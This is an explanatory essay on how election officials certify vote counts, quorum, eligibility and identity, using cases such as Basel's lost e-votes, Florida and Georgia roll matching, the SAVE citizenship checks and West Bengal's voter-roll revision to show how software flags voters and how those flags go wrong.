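# Automated certification of vote counts, quorum, eligibility and identity

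## What certification does and why legitimacy depends on it

Certification officially declares a fact, which allows other people to act on it. An election board certifies a vote total, and the winner takes office. A clerk certifies that enough members attended a meeting, and the meeting's resolutions bind people who did not attend. Software already does much of the work behind these declarations, such as matching voter lists and adding up ballots, and more capable artificial intelligence (AI) could do more of it.

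On 8 March 2026, officials in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not read 2,048 electronic votes and left them out of every total in the official result (Kanton Basel-Stadt, *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 8. März 2026*, 2026). The canton blamed a USB stick needed to decrypt the ballot box, according to Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted*.

On 3 November, scanners in all but one of the municipalities of Westchester County, New York, rejected voters' paper ballots (Katz, *Programming update led to Westchester election machine problems; county executive ‘furious’*, 2026). The ballots went into emergency bags, and election staff scanned 79,447 of them over the next two days (News 12, *Westchester County scans 79,447 emergency ballots as counting continues*, 2026).

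Equipment failed in both places. Westchester still had something that people could read.

A *procedural fact* is a fact that determines, under a rule, whether an act is valid, such as a vote total, a quorum (the minimum attendance a body needs to act), or a person's eligibility or identity. If the rule requires fifty members and only forty-nine attend, the meeting's votes have no effect.

The *certifier* is the person, body or system whose output others treat as the certified fact, regardless of who holds the title. If a board signs whatever total the counting software prints without comparing it with anything, the software is the certifier.

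An *evidence trail* is a set of records, kept separately from the certifier, that someone else can use to work out the certified fact again. A counting program's log of its own work does not qualify, because one fault in the program can corrupt both the total and the log.

### Four facts and the evidence for them

An election or formal vote depends mainly on four procedural facts: eligibility, identity, presence and the count. The evidence for some of these lasts much longer than the evidence for others.

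Eligibility is whether a person has the right to vote. The evidence is documentary (age, citizenship, address, in some places a criminal record), and several offices keep it for their own purposes. Most of it survives for decades after the election. But eligibility can change when people move, turn eighteen or acquire a citizenship, so a later check needs the register as it stood on election day. An office that overwrites its list every night no longer has that version.

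An identity check is meant to establish whether the person asking to vote is the one on the list. At a polling place, an official looks for a few seconds at the voter's face and perhaps a document or signature. The record left afterwards is usually a tick or signature beside a name, which proves little more than that somebody claimed the name. A postal vote leaves a signed envelope that a reviewer can take time to examine, but nobody watched the voter sign it. An office could keep a photograph of each voter and repeat the comparison later, but it would then hold a file of everyone who voted.

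A quorum is easiest to verify during the meeting, when anyone in the room can count the members present. Afterward, the only evidence is a record made at the time, such as the list of members sitting silent in the chamber that the U.S. House of Representatives used to establish a quorum before *United States v. Ballin* (1892). A reviewer can check a list of names, because a member who was abroad that day can object to being on it, but cannot check a minute that reads only "a quorum was present."

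Paper ballots are an unusually good record of a vote because they remain after the count and can be counted again. That is why Westchester could recover. News 12's *Board of Elections* (2026) reported that staff had scanned every emergency ballot by 10 November, subject to verification. A machine that keeps votes only in its memory provides a much weaker record, because rereading the memory gives the same figures whether or not they match what the voters chose. Encrypted ballots can survive intact and still be useless to anyone without the key, as in Basel.

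In a secret ballot, officials deliberately cut the link between voter and vote, so no one can find an impostor's ballot once it is in the box. A recount can correct bad addition but cannot remove a vote that should not have been cast, so officials have to catch mistakes about eligibility and identity before people vote.

### A final ruling and a correct ruling

Someone must have the final say on these facts, or no winner could ever take office. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) used the scorer in a game to work out what having the final say does and does not involve. He was arguing against the sceptical view that the law is simply whatever judges say it is.

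Hart begins with a game in which the players keep score themselves. A player who states the score honestly is trying to apply the scoring rule to what has happened on the field, and the players mostly agree. Then they appoint an official scorer and add a rule that the scorer's rulings are final. From then on a player's own tally has no effect on the result, and in that sense "the score is what the scorer says it is".

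The scoring rule is still the same, though, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A scorer who is drunk, careless or dishonest may record a run when the batsman never moved. The run counts, but recording it was still a mistake. In Hart's words, the scorer's rulings are "though final, not infallible". The players can add an appeal to a higher official, but appeals have to stop somewhere, and whoever hears the last one is fallible too.

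Hart contrasts this with a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to announce. The scorer could not make an error in that game, because there would be nothing to get right or wrong. A cricket player who keeps a private tally applies the same rule as the scorer, without the authority, whereas a player in scorer's discretion could only guess what the scorer will announce.

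One game can turn into the other. Players can put up with an occasional bad ruling and still be playing cricket. But if bad rulings become frequent, or the scorer openly rejects the scoring rule, at some point the players either stop accepting the rulings or are playing a different game. Hart doesn't say how many bad rulings that takes, and probably no one could.

The comparison with courts is looser than the comparison with election officials. Legal rules have what Hart calls an open texture, a margin where the rule's words do not settle the case and the judge must choose. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* interprets Hart as granting that judges have discretion and denying only that it goes as far as scorer's discretion. Procedural facts have a margin too (a smudged mark on a ballot, a student with two addresses), but it is narrow. The number of ballots marked for a given candidate is usually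 clear, so a certifier who announces a different number cannot justify it by appealing to open texture.

Hart's example also assumes that the players and the crowd can see the batsman, which is how they know the run was false. If they couldn't, the scorer would still be bound by the scoring rule, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the scorer was following it. They would find the game hard to distinguish from scorer's discretion. An evidence trail restores their ability to check.

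### The enrolled bill rule

Courts sometimes treat a certificate as final and refuse to consider evidence against it. The U.S. Supreme Court did so in *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), a dispute over import duties.

Three importing firms that had paid duties on woollens, silks, laces and cottons under the Tariff Act of 1 October 1890 argued that the act was not law. They said the bill that passed both houses of Congress contained a section 30, which gave tobacco dealers a rebate, and that the final copy lacked it. The Speaker of the House, the Vice-President as president of the Senate, and President Benjamin Harrison had all signed that final copy, known as the enrolled bill. If the importers were right, these officials had signed a text that Congress never passed. The importers cited the published record of proceedings and committee reports as evidence.

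Justice Harlan concedes that the presiding officers have no authority to attest a bill that Congress did not pass, and that the President has none to approve it. But he limits the evidence a court may consult when somebody disputes whether Congress passed a bill. Once the presiding officers have signed the bill in open session, the President has approved it and the government has filed it in the public archives, its authentication is "complete and unimpeachable". The Court never decided whether section 30 had gone missing, because it held that judges may not investigate the question.

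The Constitution does not mention the signatures that have this effect. The importers relied on the clause that requires each house to keep a journal. Harlan replied that the journal exists to make legislators answerable to the public, and that the signing of bills rests on usage and the houses' own rules, which Congress was free to adopt.

Much of the opinion compares harms, partly by citing state judges. New Jersey's chief justice had described legislative journals as the product of loose and hasty notes, and had warned that anyone with access to them could undo a statute by altering a few lines. A California court thought it better for a provision to occasionally become law "through mistake, or even fraud" than for every act to stay open to challenge forever. Mississippi's court imagined justices of the peace having to search the journals to determine whether a statute was valid.

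The rule ends disputes because a trader, a tax collector or a court can read the statute book and rely on it. The Mississippi case, *Ex parte Wren*, shows the drawback. The journals showed that both houses had agreed to amendments that were missing from the text the governor approved, and the court enforced the text without them.

The weakest part of Harlan's opinion is his answer to the worst case, in which officials pass off a bill that Congress had not passed. He wrote that this would take a conspiracy among the presiding officers, the committees on enrolled bills and the clerks, which was "too remote to be seriously considered". But a clerk who skipped a section while copying could have caused the omission the importers alleged, without any conspiracy. Harlan's argument also relies on the number of people who would have to go wrong together, so it loses its force where a single program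 prepares the text and everyone else signs it.

State courts were divided on the rule at the time. According to a survey that the government's lawyers attached to their brief, courts in about twenty states let the journals override the signed act, while courts in about a dozen leaned the other way. Harlan explained many of the contrary cases by the wording of state constitutions. The Illinois constitution, for example, required three readings of each bill and a majority of all elected members, and the state's courts wanted written proof of each step. Arkansas courts also consulted the journals, but their judges hinted in three cases that they would have preferred the stricter English rule.

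The importers in this case had records, but no court was willing to read them. A certification system needs both records that survive and a rule that lets somebody use them.

### Rightful authority and public acceptance

People call a certified result legitimate in two senses. They may mean that it has rightful authority because the proper certifier applied the rule and declared the result. Or they may mean that it has public acceptance because people, above all those on the losing side, treat the matter as settled. A poll can measure public acceptance, since it depends on what people believe, but rightful authority depends on what happened and what the rules required.

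Certification has to establish both an officeholder's right to govern and the public's willingness to obey, because almost nobody sees a vote total directly. The right comes from the votes, but the willingness comes mostly from the announcement. If the announcement names the wrong winner, the public obeys someone who has no right to govern, and nobody notices.

A correct result can also have rightful authority and still be distrusted. After the 2020 presidential election, officials in Georgia recounted the state's paper ballots by hand and confirmed that Joe Biden had won there, but many Republican voters still believed he had lost. Basel's case is less clear-cut. The closest of the canton's results was on a climate fund initiative, which lost there by 33,938 votes to 27,280, so 2,048 more votes in favour would not have come close to reversing it. In Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Interpellation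 Nr. 28 (März 2026) betreffend peinliche Panne beim e-Voting oder mehr?* (2026), a member of the cantonal parliament accepted that the outcome was certainly safe but still wrote that trust had been badly battered. Swissinfo reported that prosecutors opened an inquiry into possible electoral fraud and that one would-be voter stood outside the city hall with a sign that read "My vote doesn't count". The outcome had rightful authority, but her complaint was correct, because the canton had failed some two thousand people who had a right to take part.

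Acceptance of a wrong result is harder to document because it attracts less attention. In Hart's example of the phantom run, the game continues as normal if nobody was watching the batsman. The Mississippi statute governed people for as long as it stood, regardless of what the two houses had voted for. Whether people accept or protest an announcement is therefore weak evidence of whether it was right. An evidence trail can bring people's beliefs into line with the facts, but only if they are willing to look at it or trust someone who has.

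### Two ways to be wrong

A certifier can make two kinds of error. *False acceptance* is certifying a false claim, such as when it lets an impostor vote. *False rejection* is refusing to certify a true claim, such as when it turns away an eligible voter.

A doorman who turns away an adult will hear about it immediately, but a seventeen-year-old he lets in has every reason to keep quiet. Complaints therefore reveal mostly false rejections. Someone has to look for false acceptances, using evidence kept after the decision. False rejections are sometimes easy to repair. When Westchester's scanners refused valid ballots, the county could still count them because it had kept the paper.

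Stricter checks usually let through fewer invalid results but reject more valid ones. In 1892 the Supreme Court accepted that a text Congress had not passed might occasionally be treated as law, so that a clerk's untidy journal could not invalidate laws that Congress had passed. The right balance depends on whom each error harms and whether anyone can correct it.

It also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the thing being searched for is among all the cases checked. Suppose that 1,000 people come to the bar in a week and ten of them are under age. The doorman spots nine of the ten and wrongly doubts 2% of the 990 adults, or about twenty people. Roughly two in three of the 29 people he suspects are therefore adults, although he judges about 98% of all customers correctly.

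When software raises a doubt of this kind, the output is called a *flag*. It marks a person or record as doubtful before anyone has decided the case. The doorman can settle most doubts by asking for a second document. The same arithmetic applies to a program that searches a register of millions for the few names that do not belong there, but the people it flags are not present to be asked.

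## Checking who is entitled to vote by matching databases

A voter roll lists the people an election office accepted when they registered. Some of them later die, move away or lose the right to vote, and a few were never eligible. The office rarely learns this from the voters themselves, so staff compare the roll with lists that other agencies keep, such as death records, criminal records, driving licence records, immigration files and the rolls of other states. Software does most of this comparison, which is called record matching.

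### From two lists to a removal

To find registered voters who have died, an election office must first choose which fields to compare. A full Social Security number (SSN) would settle most cases because the US government issues each number to only one person, but many voter files hold just the last four digits and some entries have none. Nearly every list has names and dates of birth, so most matching starts with those.

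The program then cleans both lists to remove trivial differences. It puts names into capitals, removes accents, hyphens and apostrophes, and writes every date in the same order. Cleaning cannot fix differences in what clerks typed, such as "Garcia Lopez" on one list and "Lopez" on the other for the same woman. Transliteration adds more differences, as voters discovered during India's recent roll revision. Some offices also enter 1 January when they do not know a birthday, which makes different people's records look alike.

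The program then compares the records. In an exact match, every chosen field must agree. In an approximate match, the program gives each pair of records a score, and near misses such as "Jon" and "John" still raise it. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, set out the standard method. For each field, the method divides the rate at which two records of the same person agree by the rate at which two strangers' records agree by chance. If records of the same person show the same birth date 98% of the time, and strangers' records do so once in 18,250 pairs, a shared birth date multiplies the odds that the records belong to one person by about 17,900. A shared surname multiplies the odds by only about 120 if the name is Smith, but by nearly 100,000 if one person in 100,000 has it. A disagreement lowers the odds. The program multiplies the factors for all the fields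 together, assuming that the fields are independent.

Someone then has to set a threshold, the score above which the program reports a match. A lower threshold flags more dead voters whose names a clerk misspelled, but it also wrongly flags more living voters with similar details. Software that compares signatures or faces needs a threshold too.

Each reported match is a flag. Depending on the law and the office, staff may then pull the paper file, write to the voter or cancel the registration. The technology does not require anyone to review the case before the registration is cancelled.

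### Why strangers match

Some matches on name and date of birth are coincidences. Among 1,000 people called Maria Garcia, born over a span of 50 years, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible pairs. Fifty years contain about 18,250 dates, so each pair has about one chance in 18,250 of sharing a birth date. We would therefore expect 499,500 / 18,250 ≈ 27 pairs of different people with the same name and date of birth. The real number would be somewhat higher, because names go in and out of fashion and people who share one tend to be close in age.

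The number of chance matches grows roughly with the square of the number of people. Among 2,000 Maria Garcias, there would be about 110 matching pairs. A rule that works well inside one county can therefore produce many false matches across a whole country. Also comparing the last four digits of the SSN would cut the chance matches by a factor of 10,000, if both lists include the digits without typos.

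### The base-rate calculation

A formula extends the doorman's arithmetic to a voter roll. Let *p* be the base rate, here the share of registrants who are ineligible. Let *s* be the share of ineligible registrants the check catches, and *f* the share of eligible registrants it wrongly flags. Then:

share of flags that are right = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose that 500 of 1,000,000 registrants are ineligible, and that the check catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It catches 475 ineligible people and misses 25, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,500 eligible people. Only about a third of the flags are right, although the check classifies 99.9% of registrants correctly.

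If only 50 registrants were ineligible, about 48 flags would be right and 1,000 wrong. If 500 were ineligible again but the check wrongly flagged only 0.01% of eligible voters, 475 flags would be right and about 100 wrong. An office can therefore tell very little from an advertised accuracy figure about how far to trust a flag, unless it also knows *p* and *f*.

### Florida, Georgia and Crosscheck

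Florida did not let people with felony convictions vote unless the state had restored their rights. Before the 2000 presidential election, it paid a company called Database Technologies to list possible felons by comparing the voter roll with criminal records. State officials asked for loose matching, in which a surname could count as a match if 80% of its letters agreed, and left county election supervisors to find the mistakes. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, in *Voting Irregularities in Florida During the 2000 Presidential Election* (2001), found that in Miami-Dade County at least 14% of the people on the list did not belong there. Some supervisors ignored the list because they distrusted it, while others removed the people on it from the roll. George W. Bush won the state by 537 votes, and nobody knows how many eligible voters the list kept from voting.

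Under Georgia's "exact match" rule, staff compared each new voter registration application with driving licence or Social Security records and held it as pending if the details differed, even by a hyphen or a mistyped letter. In October 2018 the Associated Press reported that about 53,000 applications were pending and that nearly 70% of them came from Black applicants, who made up about a third of the state's population. Brian Kemp, the official in charge of the rolls, was running for governor at the time. Pending applicants could still vote if they showed photo identification, and a 2019 law let most of them onto the roll.

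Whether a loose or a strict matching threshold is more cautious depends on whether voters lose their registration because of a match or a mismatch. Loose matching hurt voters in Florida, where they lost it because of a match, and strict matching hurt voters in Georgia, where they lost it because of a mismatch.

Interstate Crosscheck looked for people registered in two states. Kansas ran it from 2005, and by 2017 more than two dozen states were sending in their rolls. It returned pairs of registrations that matched on first name, last name and date of birth, the same comparison that produces the 27 pairs of Maria Garcias.

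Sharad Goel, Marc Meredith and colleagues tested what would happen if states acted on such lists in *One Person, One Vote* (2020). They first took a national file of people recorded as voting in 2012 and counted the pairs with the same name and birth date. They then subtracted the number of pairs expected by chance, given how common each name was and how births are distributed across the calendar. From the remainder, they estimated that at most about one voter in 4,000 had voted twice. Even this was probably too high, because a comparison of signed poll books with the electronic records showed that clerks sometimes mark the wrong person as having voted. A small rate of such errors could account for many of the apparent double votes.

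Goel and colleagues used the lists that Crosscheck had sent to Iowa, which included SSN digits and voting histories. Crosscheck had suggested that states cancel the older registration in each matched pair. They estimated that following that advice would impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. Many pairs belonged to two different people, and the older registration was sometimes the one a voter was actually using. Kansas suspended the programme in 2019 to settle a lawsuit.

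### How the SAVE citizenship check works

The largest current matching effort in the United States is meant to find noncitizens on the voter rolls. Most states ask people registering to vote to swear, under penalty of perjury, that they are citizens, but do not ask for proof. Since 2025, states have been able to check those statements with a federal system called SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements).

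Congress created SAVE in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of people applying for public benefits. According to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), for nearly forty years it mainly searched the immigration records of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Users had to enter a DHS number for one person at a time, and election offices rarely had those numbers.

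In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give state officials a way to check voters' citizenship. By 22 May DHS had connected SAVE to the master file of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which covers most Americans, and allowed users to search in bulk and by Social Security number. A deputy at U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS branch that runs SAVE, boasted that his team had tested and deployed the tool in two weeks, according to a recording obtained by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. DHS published the formal public notice, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records*, on 31 October, five months after the launch.

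The government's lawyers described a bulk search in the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026), and the ruling they attached to it fills in the details:

1. A state official enters each voter's first name, last name, date of birth and full or partial SSN in a spreadsheet and uploads it.
2. SAVE sends the data to SSA, whose computers look for each person in the master file. They return whether the SSN, name and birth date match, along with a citizenship code, a place of birth, a death indicator and an immigration number if the file has one.
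3. If the code is the one for a US citizen, or the file lists the person as dead, the search ends there and the state gets that result.
4. If SSA's data do not confirm citizenship but somebody has supplied an immigration number, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems. An analyst reviews any case that remains open.
5. If there is no immigration number, the automatic search stops. The state receives a message telling it to resubmit with more information, and its agreement with DHS tells it to ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

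### Why naturalised citizens are flagged

The citizenship code is the weak point. SSA mostly learns whether people are citizens when they apply for a number. An immigrant often applies soon after arriving and may become a citizen many years later. New citizens don't have to tell SSA until they need a replacement card or claim a benefit, so the old code can stay in the file for decades.

DHS staff wrote before the public notice that gaps in SSA's data could cause "incomplete or false results". SSA warned that the information was accurate for its own purposes but might be out of date for others. One voter in the lawsuit, a naturalised citizen in Virginia, tried and failed to correct the SSA record before the November 2025 elections.

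Children who immigrate are another common case, because they can become citizens automatically when a parent does, without any ceremony or new record. Hanna (2026), in *Critics fear a midterm purge as the Trump administration promotes program*, reported that Anthony Nel came from South Africa at 8 and became a citizen through his parents at 16. SAVE flagged him at 29, after he had voted regularly since he was 18.

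DHS holds the best evidence of naturalisation, but a USCIS official told Missouri that SAVE could not search some of those records without the voter's DHS number, which staff cannot always find. USCIS cleared some people after it added passport data. One was a Missouri voter whom SAVE had marked as a noncitizen in October 2025 and identified as a citizen in a later search.

An office can eliminate a coincidence like the Maria Garcias by comparing more fields. This does not help with a stale code, because SAVE has already found the right person and the information itself is out of date. Repeating the search later returns the same answer unless somebody has updated a record in between.

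### What counties found

Texas matched its whole roll of more than 18 million voters against citizenship records, and in October 2025 its secretary of state, Jane Nelson, reported that the match had flagged 2,724 potential noncitizens. Her office sent the names to the counties and told them to investigate, ask for proof of citizenship and remove people who did not reply. The office had not checked the names first, and a spokesperson explained that it is not an investigative agency.

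Counties could easily check the citizenship of some flagged voters, because the Texas Department of Public Safety requires proof of it from people who register to vote while getting a driving licence. Several counties asked the department about their flagged voters and found the proof on file. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune got data from 97 of the 177 counties with flagged voters. At least 87 people in 29 counties were citizens, more than 5% of the flagged voters the counties had looked into.

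Missouri searched only about 6,000 voters whom it already had reason to doubt. This should have made the flags more reliable by raising the share of noncitizens among those searched. It did not help much, perhaps because people with old signs of foreign citizenship tend to be the same naturalised people whose SSA codes are out of date. In November 2025 the state told county clerks to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting before anyone had verified the results. Clerks recognised neighbours, colleagues and people they had registered at naturalisation ceremonies on the lists. In January 2026 the state sent out much shorter lists.

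| County | Voters flagged | Flags shown to be wrong | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | 84 | at least 12 | at least 14% |
| Travis, Texas | 97 | 11 or 65 | 11% or 67% |
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |

All but one of these figures come from ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. Those outlets counted 11 people in Travis County who had already proved their citizenship to the state, but The Washington Times (2026) quoted a county filing that gave the number as 65.

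Staff in Denton County got a clear answer for only 26 of the 84 people flagged. Twelve were citizens, and fourteen had marked on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but election workers had registered them anyway. The citizenship of the other 58 is still unknown, so the share of wrong flags could be anywhere from 14% to 83%. The county's elections administrator removed those who missed the deadline, as the state had instructed, although he suspected that most of them were citizens.

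It is hard to say who decided that these 58 people were ineligible. DHS says that SAVE never declares anyone a noncitizen and that states make the decision. Texas passed the names to its counties, and the county treated flagged voters who did not reply by a deadline as ineligible. DHS had also referred more than 20,000 flagged voters to its investigative branch by March 2026, according to The Washington Times.

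### How accurate is SAVE?

USCIS reports to Congress an accuracy rate that covers only the cases its analysts review by hand. The Washington Times found that the agency had cut its target from 99% to 97%, and that the actual rate fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025. USCIS said cases had become more complex and that it had lost experienced staff. SAVE could not have wrongly flagged 2% of the 60 million registrations that states had run by then, because it flagged only about 24,000 people in total, or 400 per million.

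Hanna reported that the number of registrations had reached at least 67 million by May 2026. In September the Department of Justice gave a newer count of 28,635 potential noncitizens, against more than 65 million voters confirmed as citizens, or about 440 flags per million.

The best estimate of how many flags are wrong comes from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank that studied four jurisdictions with detailed records and found that 22% of the flagged people were citizens (News From The States, *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters*, 2026). News coverage can easily confuse the two rates in the base-rate formula. *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that SAVE had misidentified at least one in five American voters, but the 22% applies only to flagged voters. One in five of all voters would be more than 13 million people.

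If the 22% held nationally, about 97 of every 440 flags would fall on citizens, so SAVE would wrongly flag roughly one citizen in 10,000, a tenth of the 0.1% in the illustration above. But the errors do not fall evenly. Naturalised citizens made up about a tenth of eligible voters in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center. If nearly all the wrong flags land on them, their risk is closer to one in 1,000, and voters born in the United States face almost none.

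None of these figures measures how many noncitizens SAVE wrongly passes. Measuring this would require checking the citizenship documents of a random sample of the voters it passed.

### The courts and the midterms

The League of Women Voters, a civic group, and others sued over the expanded SAVE system in September 2025. On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that it broke the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make decisions, and she set it aside. On 4 September the D.C. Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to suspend her ruling. The government had argued that any harm to voters came from the states, not from SAVE, but the court reasoned that states use the system because they expect to act on its results. Texas had already cancelled some citizens' registrations.

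The Supreme Court suspended the lower court's order three weeks later in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). According to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the majority reasoned that the lower court had stopped even individual checks, which federal law allows shortly before an election. Justice Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the majority had ignored the risk that states would cancel the registrations of recently naturalised citizens.

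The ruling came too late to change much in November, because federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election. By late September, the effort to find noncitizens had not produced purges large enough to matter, as News From The States reported in *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters* (2026). In October, a federal judge ruled that the administration's related drive to send sensitive data on millions of voters to DHS was illegal, according to *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (News From The States, 2026).

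The 90-day bar no longer applies now that the midterms are over. Votebeat's *Why the Supreme Court's latest pro-Trump ruling is unlikely to affect* (2026) had noted that the administration could resume scrutinising whole state rolls after the election. The Supreme Court's suspension lasts until the D.C. Circuit decides the appeal, which it agreed to hear quickly, and the justices deal with any further request for review. The justices also have a separate case about whether the 90-day bar protects noncitizens' registrations at all. Some states argue that it does not, because noncitizens were never properly registered, and federal appeals courts have split on the question.

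### The case for checking, and the confirmed cases

Supporters point out that federal law requires states to keep accurate rolls. Before 2025, states had no practical way to check citizenship, and Florida, Texas and others had sued DHS for failing to answer their requests. SAVE is much better than Texas's earlier attempt to check citizenship with its own data, which ended in 2019 after it had misidentified thousands of citizens as noncitizens. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, a group that supports the checks, told The Washington Times that 98% accuracy was good for a government programme.

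Some registrations are ineligible. Lucas (2026), in *7 States Uncovered Noncitizen Voter Registrations as SAVE Act Debate Heightens*, counted at least seven states that had identified noncitizens on their rolls in the first months of the year. The fourteen people in Denton are a clear example, though the election office made the mistake there. Rolls also go out of date for reasons unrelated to citizenship. The first 60 million registrations checked included about 350,000 people who appeared to have died, almost fifteen times the number of potential noncitizens. On volume alone, dead voters' records are a stronger argument for matching than noncitizens' records.

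The evidence for noncitizens voting in large numbers is much weaker. President Trump has cited a Census Bureau report as proof that it was widespread in 2020, but Wang and Joffe-Block (2026), in *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting*, found that a think tank aligned with him had ties to the report. State audits have found such voting to be rare (Brookings, *Why do so few noncitizens try to vote?*). In October 2026, the Texas secretary of state and the attorney for Maricopa County, Arizona, reported a combined 125 cases of noncitizen voting that they had confirmed or referred for investigation, out of more than 20 million registered voters, or about six per million (Declare, *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters*, 2026).

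If 22% of the 2,724 flags in Texas were wrong, about 600 citizens were on the state's list. That is nearly five times the 125 cases, some of which may prove unfounded. The comparison is rough, because a flagged citizen loses a vote only if an official cancels the registration and the citizen cannot restore it in time. Many of SAVE's defenders accept that its results need further investigation. The Bipartisan Policy Center similarly found that SAVE performs poorly as the sole test of citizenship but can be useful as a first screen. Its usefulness as a screen depends on what officials have to do before removing a flagged voter.

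## Notice, hearing and appeal after software flags a voter

A wrongly flagged voter does not lose their vote if they get a chance to answer the flag in time. Officials usually send a notice, hold a hearing and make a decision, and a voter who loses may appeal. A voter who wins an appeal after polling day is restored to the roll but has still lost their vote in that election.

Staff can handle a limited number of notices, hearings and appeals each day. Software can flag a million people overnight, while an official who spends ten minutes on each hearing gets through about fifty in a working day. When software flags people much faster than officials can hear their cases, most cases are still undecided on polling day, and whether those people can vote depends on the rules for pending cases.

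### What US law requires before removal

The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 gives the most time to voters who seem to have moved. Unless the voter confirms the move in writing, the election office must mail a notice with a prepaid reply card. It may then cancel the registration only if the voter neither replies nor votes through the next two federal general elections, which takes between two and four years. The Act also bars systematic removals in the 90 days before a federal election, which leaves some time to repair mistakes.

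The Act sets out no such waiting period, or any other procedure, for voters flagged as noncitizens, so states have written their own rules. Texas gives these voters 30 days to send in proof of citizenship. A voter who never saw the letter may first hear of the problem at the polling place. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 lets that voter cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside and count only if they later find that the voter was eligible.

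### Who has to prove what

After software flags a voter, either the voter or the election office must carry the burden of proof, and which one does can matter more than the accuracy of the software. In the earlier illustration, a check flagged 475 ineligible voters and about 1,000 eligible ones. If the voters must prove their eligibility, and one eligible voter in ten misses the notice or cannot find the papers, the office removes all 475 ineligible voters and about 100 eligible ones. If the office must instead prove that a voter is ineligible, and can find the evidence in only half of the true cases, it removes no eligible voters but leaves about 240 ineligible ones on the roll.

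India's Supreme Court accepted in *Lal Babu Hussein* (1995) that a name already on the roll is presumed to belong there. On 27 May 2026 the Court held that evidence can overturn this presumption, and that the older case covers individual disputes, not a revision of the whole roll. *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (Bose, 2026) quotes the ruling at length. Prasenjit Bose, an economist who chairs the Congress party's committee on the revision in West Bengal, is a party to the dispute, but his petition also reproduces court orders and official data.

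### The West Bengal revision

The Election Commission of India, which runs national and state elections, began a Special Intensive Revision in West Bengal in late October 2025. Each of the state's 76.6 million registered voters had to return a new form. By 16 December, 70.8 million had done so. The Commission dropped the other 5.8 million, listing most of them as dead, moved, absent or registered twice.

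The Commission also tried to link each voter to the state's roll from 2002, when it last revised the list this thoroughly. Voters could point to their own name on the old roll or to a parent's or grandparent's. The head of the Commission, Gyanesh Kumar, had promised that "the burden of proof was shifting from the citizens to the database". About 3.2 million people had no link, and officials summoned them to hearings to show one of 13 documents.

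The Commission then switched on software that looked for "logical discrepancies" among the people who did have a link. An affidavit it filed in January 2026 listed the rules. The software flagged a voter if:

- six or more voters claimed the same person as a parent;
- the voter was less than 15 or more than 50 years younger than the parent;
- the voter was less than 40 years younger than the grandparent;
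- a name on the current roll did not match the one on the old roll.

The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative outlet, described slightly different rules, which set an upper limit of 45 years and also checked whether a voter's gender matched the name. News On AIR's *Massive Irregularities Found in 2002 West Bengal Voter List During SIR* (2025) published the official counts in December.

| Discrepancy | Voters affected |
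|---|---|
| Father's name does not match | 8,501,486 |
| More than six children recorded | 2,421,133 |
| Gender recorded wrongly | 1,346,918 |
| Less than 15 years between parent and child | 1,195,230 |
| More than 50 years between parent and child | 877,736 |
| Less than 40 years between grandparent and voter | 329,152 |

These add up to about 14.7 million, more than the 13.1 million people (17% of the electorate) the software had flagged, so some voters had presumably broken more than one rule.

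Each of these rules was a fixed test that a spreadsheet could run, so none was AI in the sense of a model that learns from examples. Machine learning may have been used earlier, when computers read the old paper roll and converted Bengali names into English letters, because programs for both jobs often use it. The Commission has not published how its programs worked.

### Where the wrong flags came from

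A senior state-level official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody had tested the digitised rolls or knew whether they were 95% or 60% accurate. In late December the Commission's West Bengal office admitted in a letter that the digitisation of the 2002 roll was incomplete. Some voters had no link on the computer even though their names were on the paper copy, and the office told its staff not to summon them. Bose alleges that many got summonses anyway.

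Spelling caused many of the other flags. Members of the Oraon community write the surname Xalxo, but The Reporters' Collective found that the software converted the Bengali spelling to "Khalkho". The software also flagged people whose families had shortened Mohammed to Md or Chattopadhyay to Chatterjee, and many women who had changed their names when they married.

The number of people the family-size rule covered depended on where the Commission set the limit. According to its affidavit, only 8,682 people were claimed as a parent by ten or more voters, but 206,056 were claimed by six or more. Bose objects that an Indian family today typically has two or three children. Comparing with the parents of people who are now middle-aged is more apt and makes the rule look worse. Indian women in the early 1960s had nearly six children on average, so the large families on the 2002 roll were often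 real.

The Commission had reason to expect such errors. It had told the Supreme Court that software for finding duplicate voters gave variable results and that many suspected duplicates were not duplicates. It had dropped that software from its earlier revision in the state of Bihar.

### Fifteen million notices

By 2 January the number of flagged voters had fallen to 9.5 million, and the Commission did not publish an explanation. Press reports based on official sources said that only 2.4 million of them would get a summons. By 24 January officials had prepared more than 15 million summonses, including those for people with no link to the old roll. They had delivered 9.5 million of these, and 3 million voters had attended a hearing. The final roll was due three weeks later.

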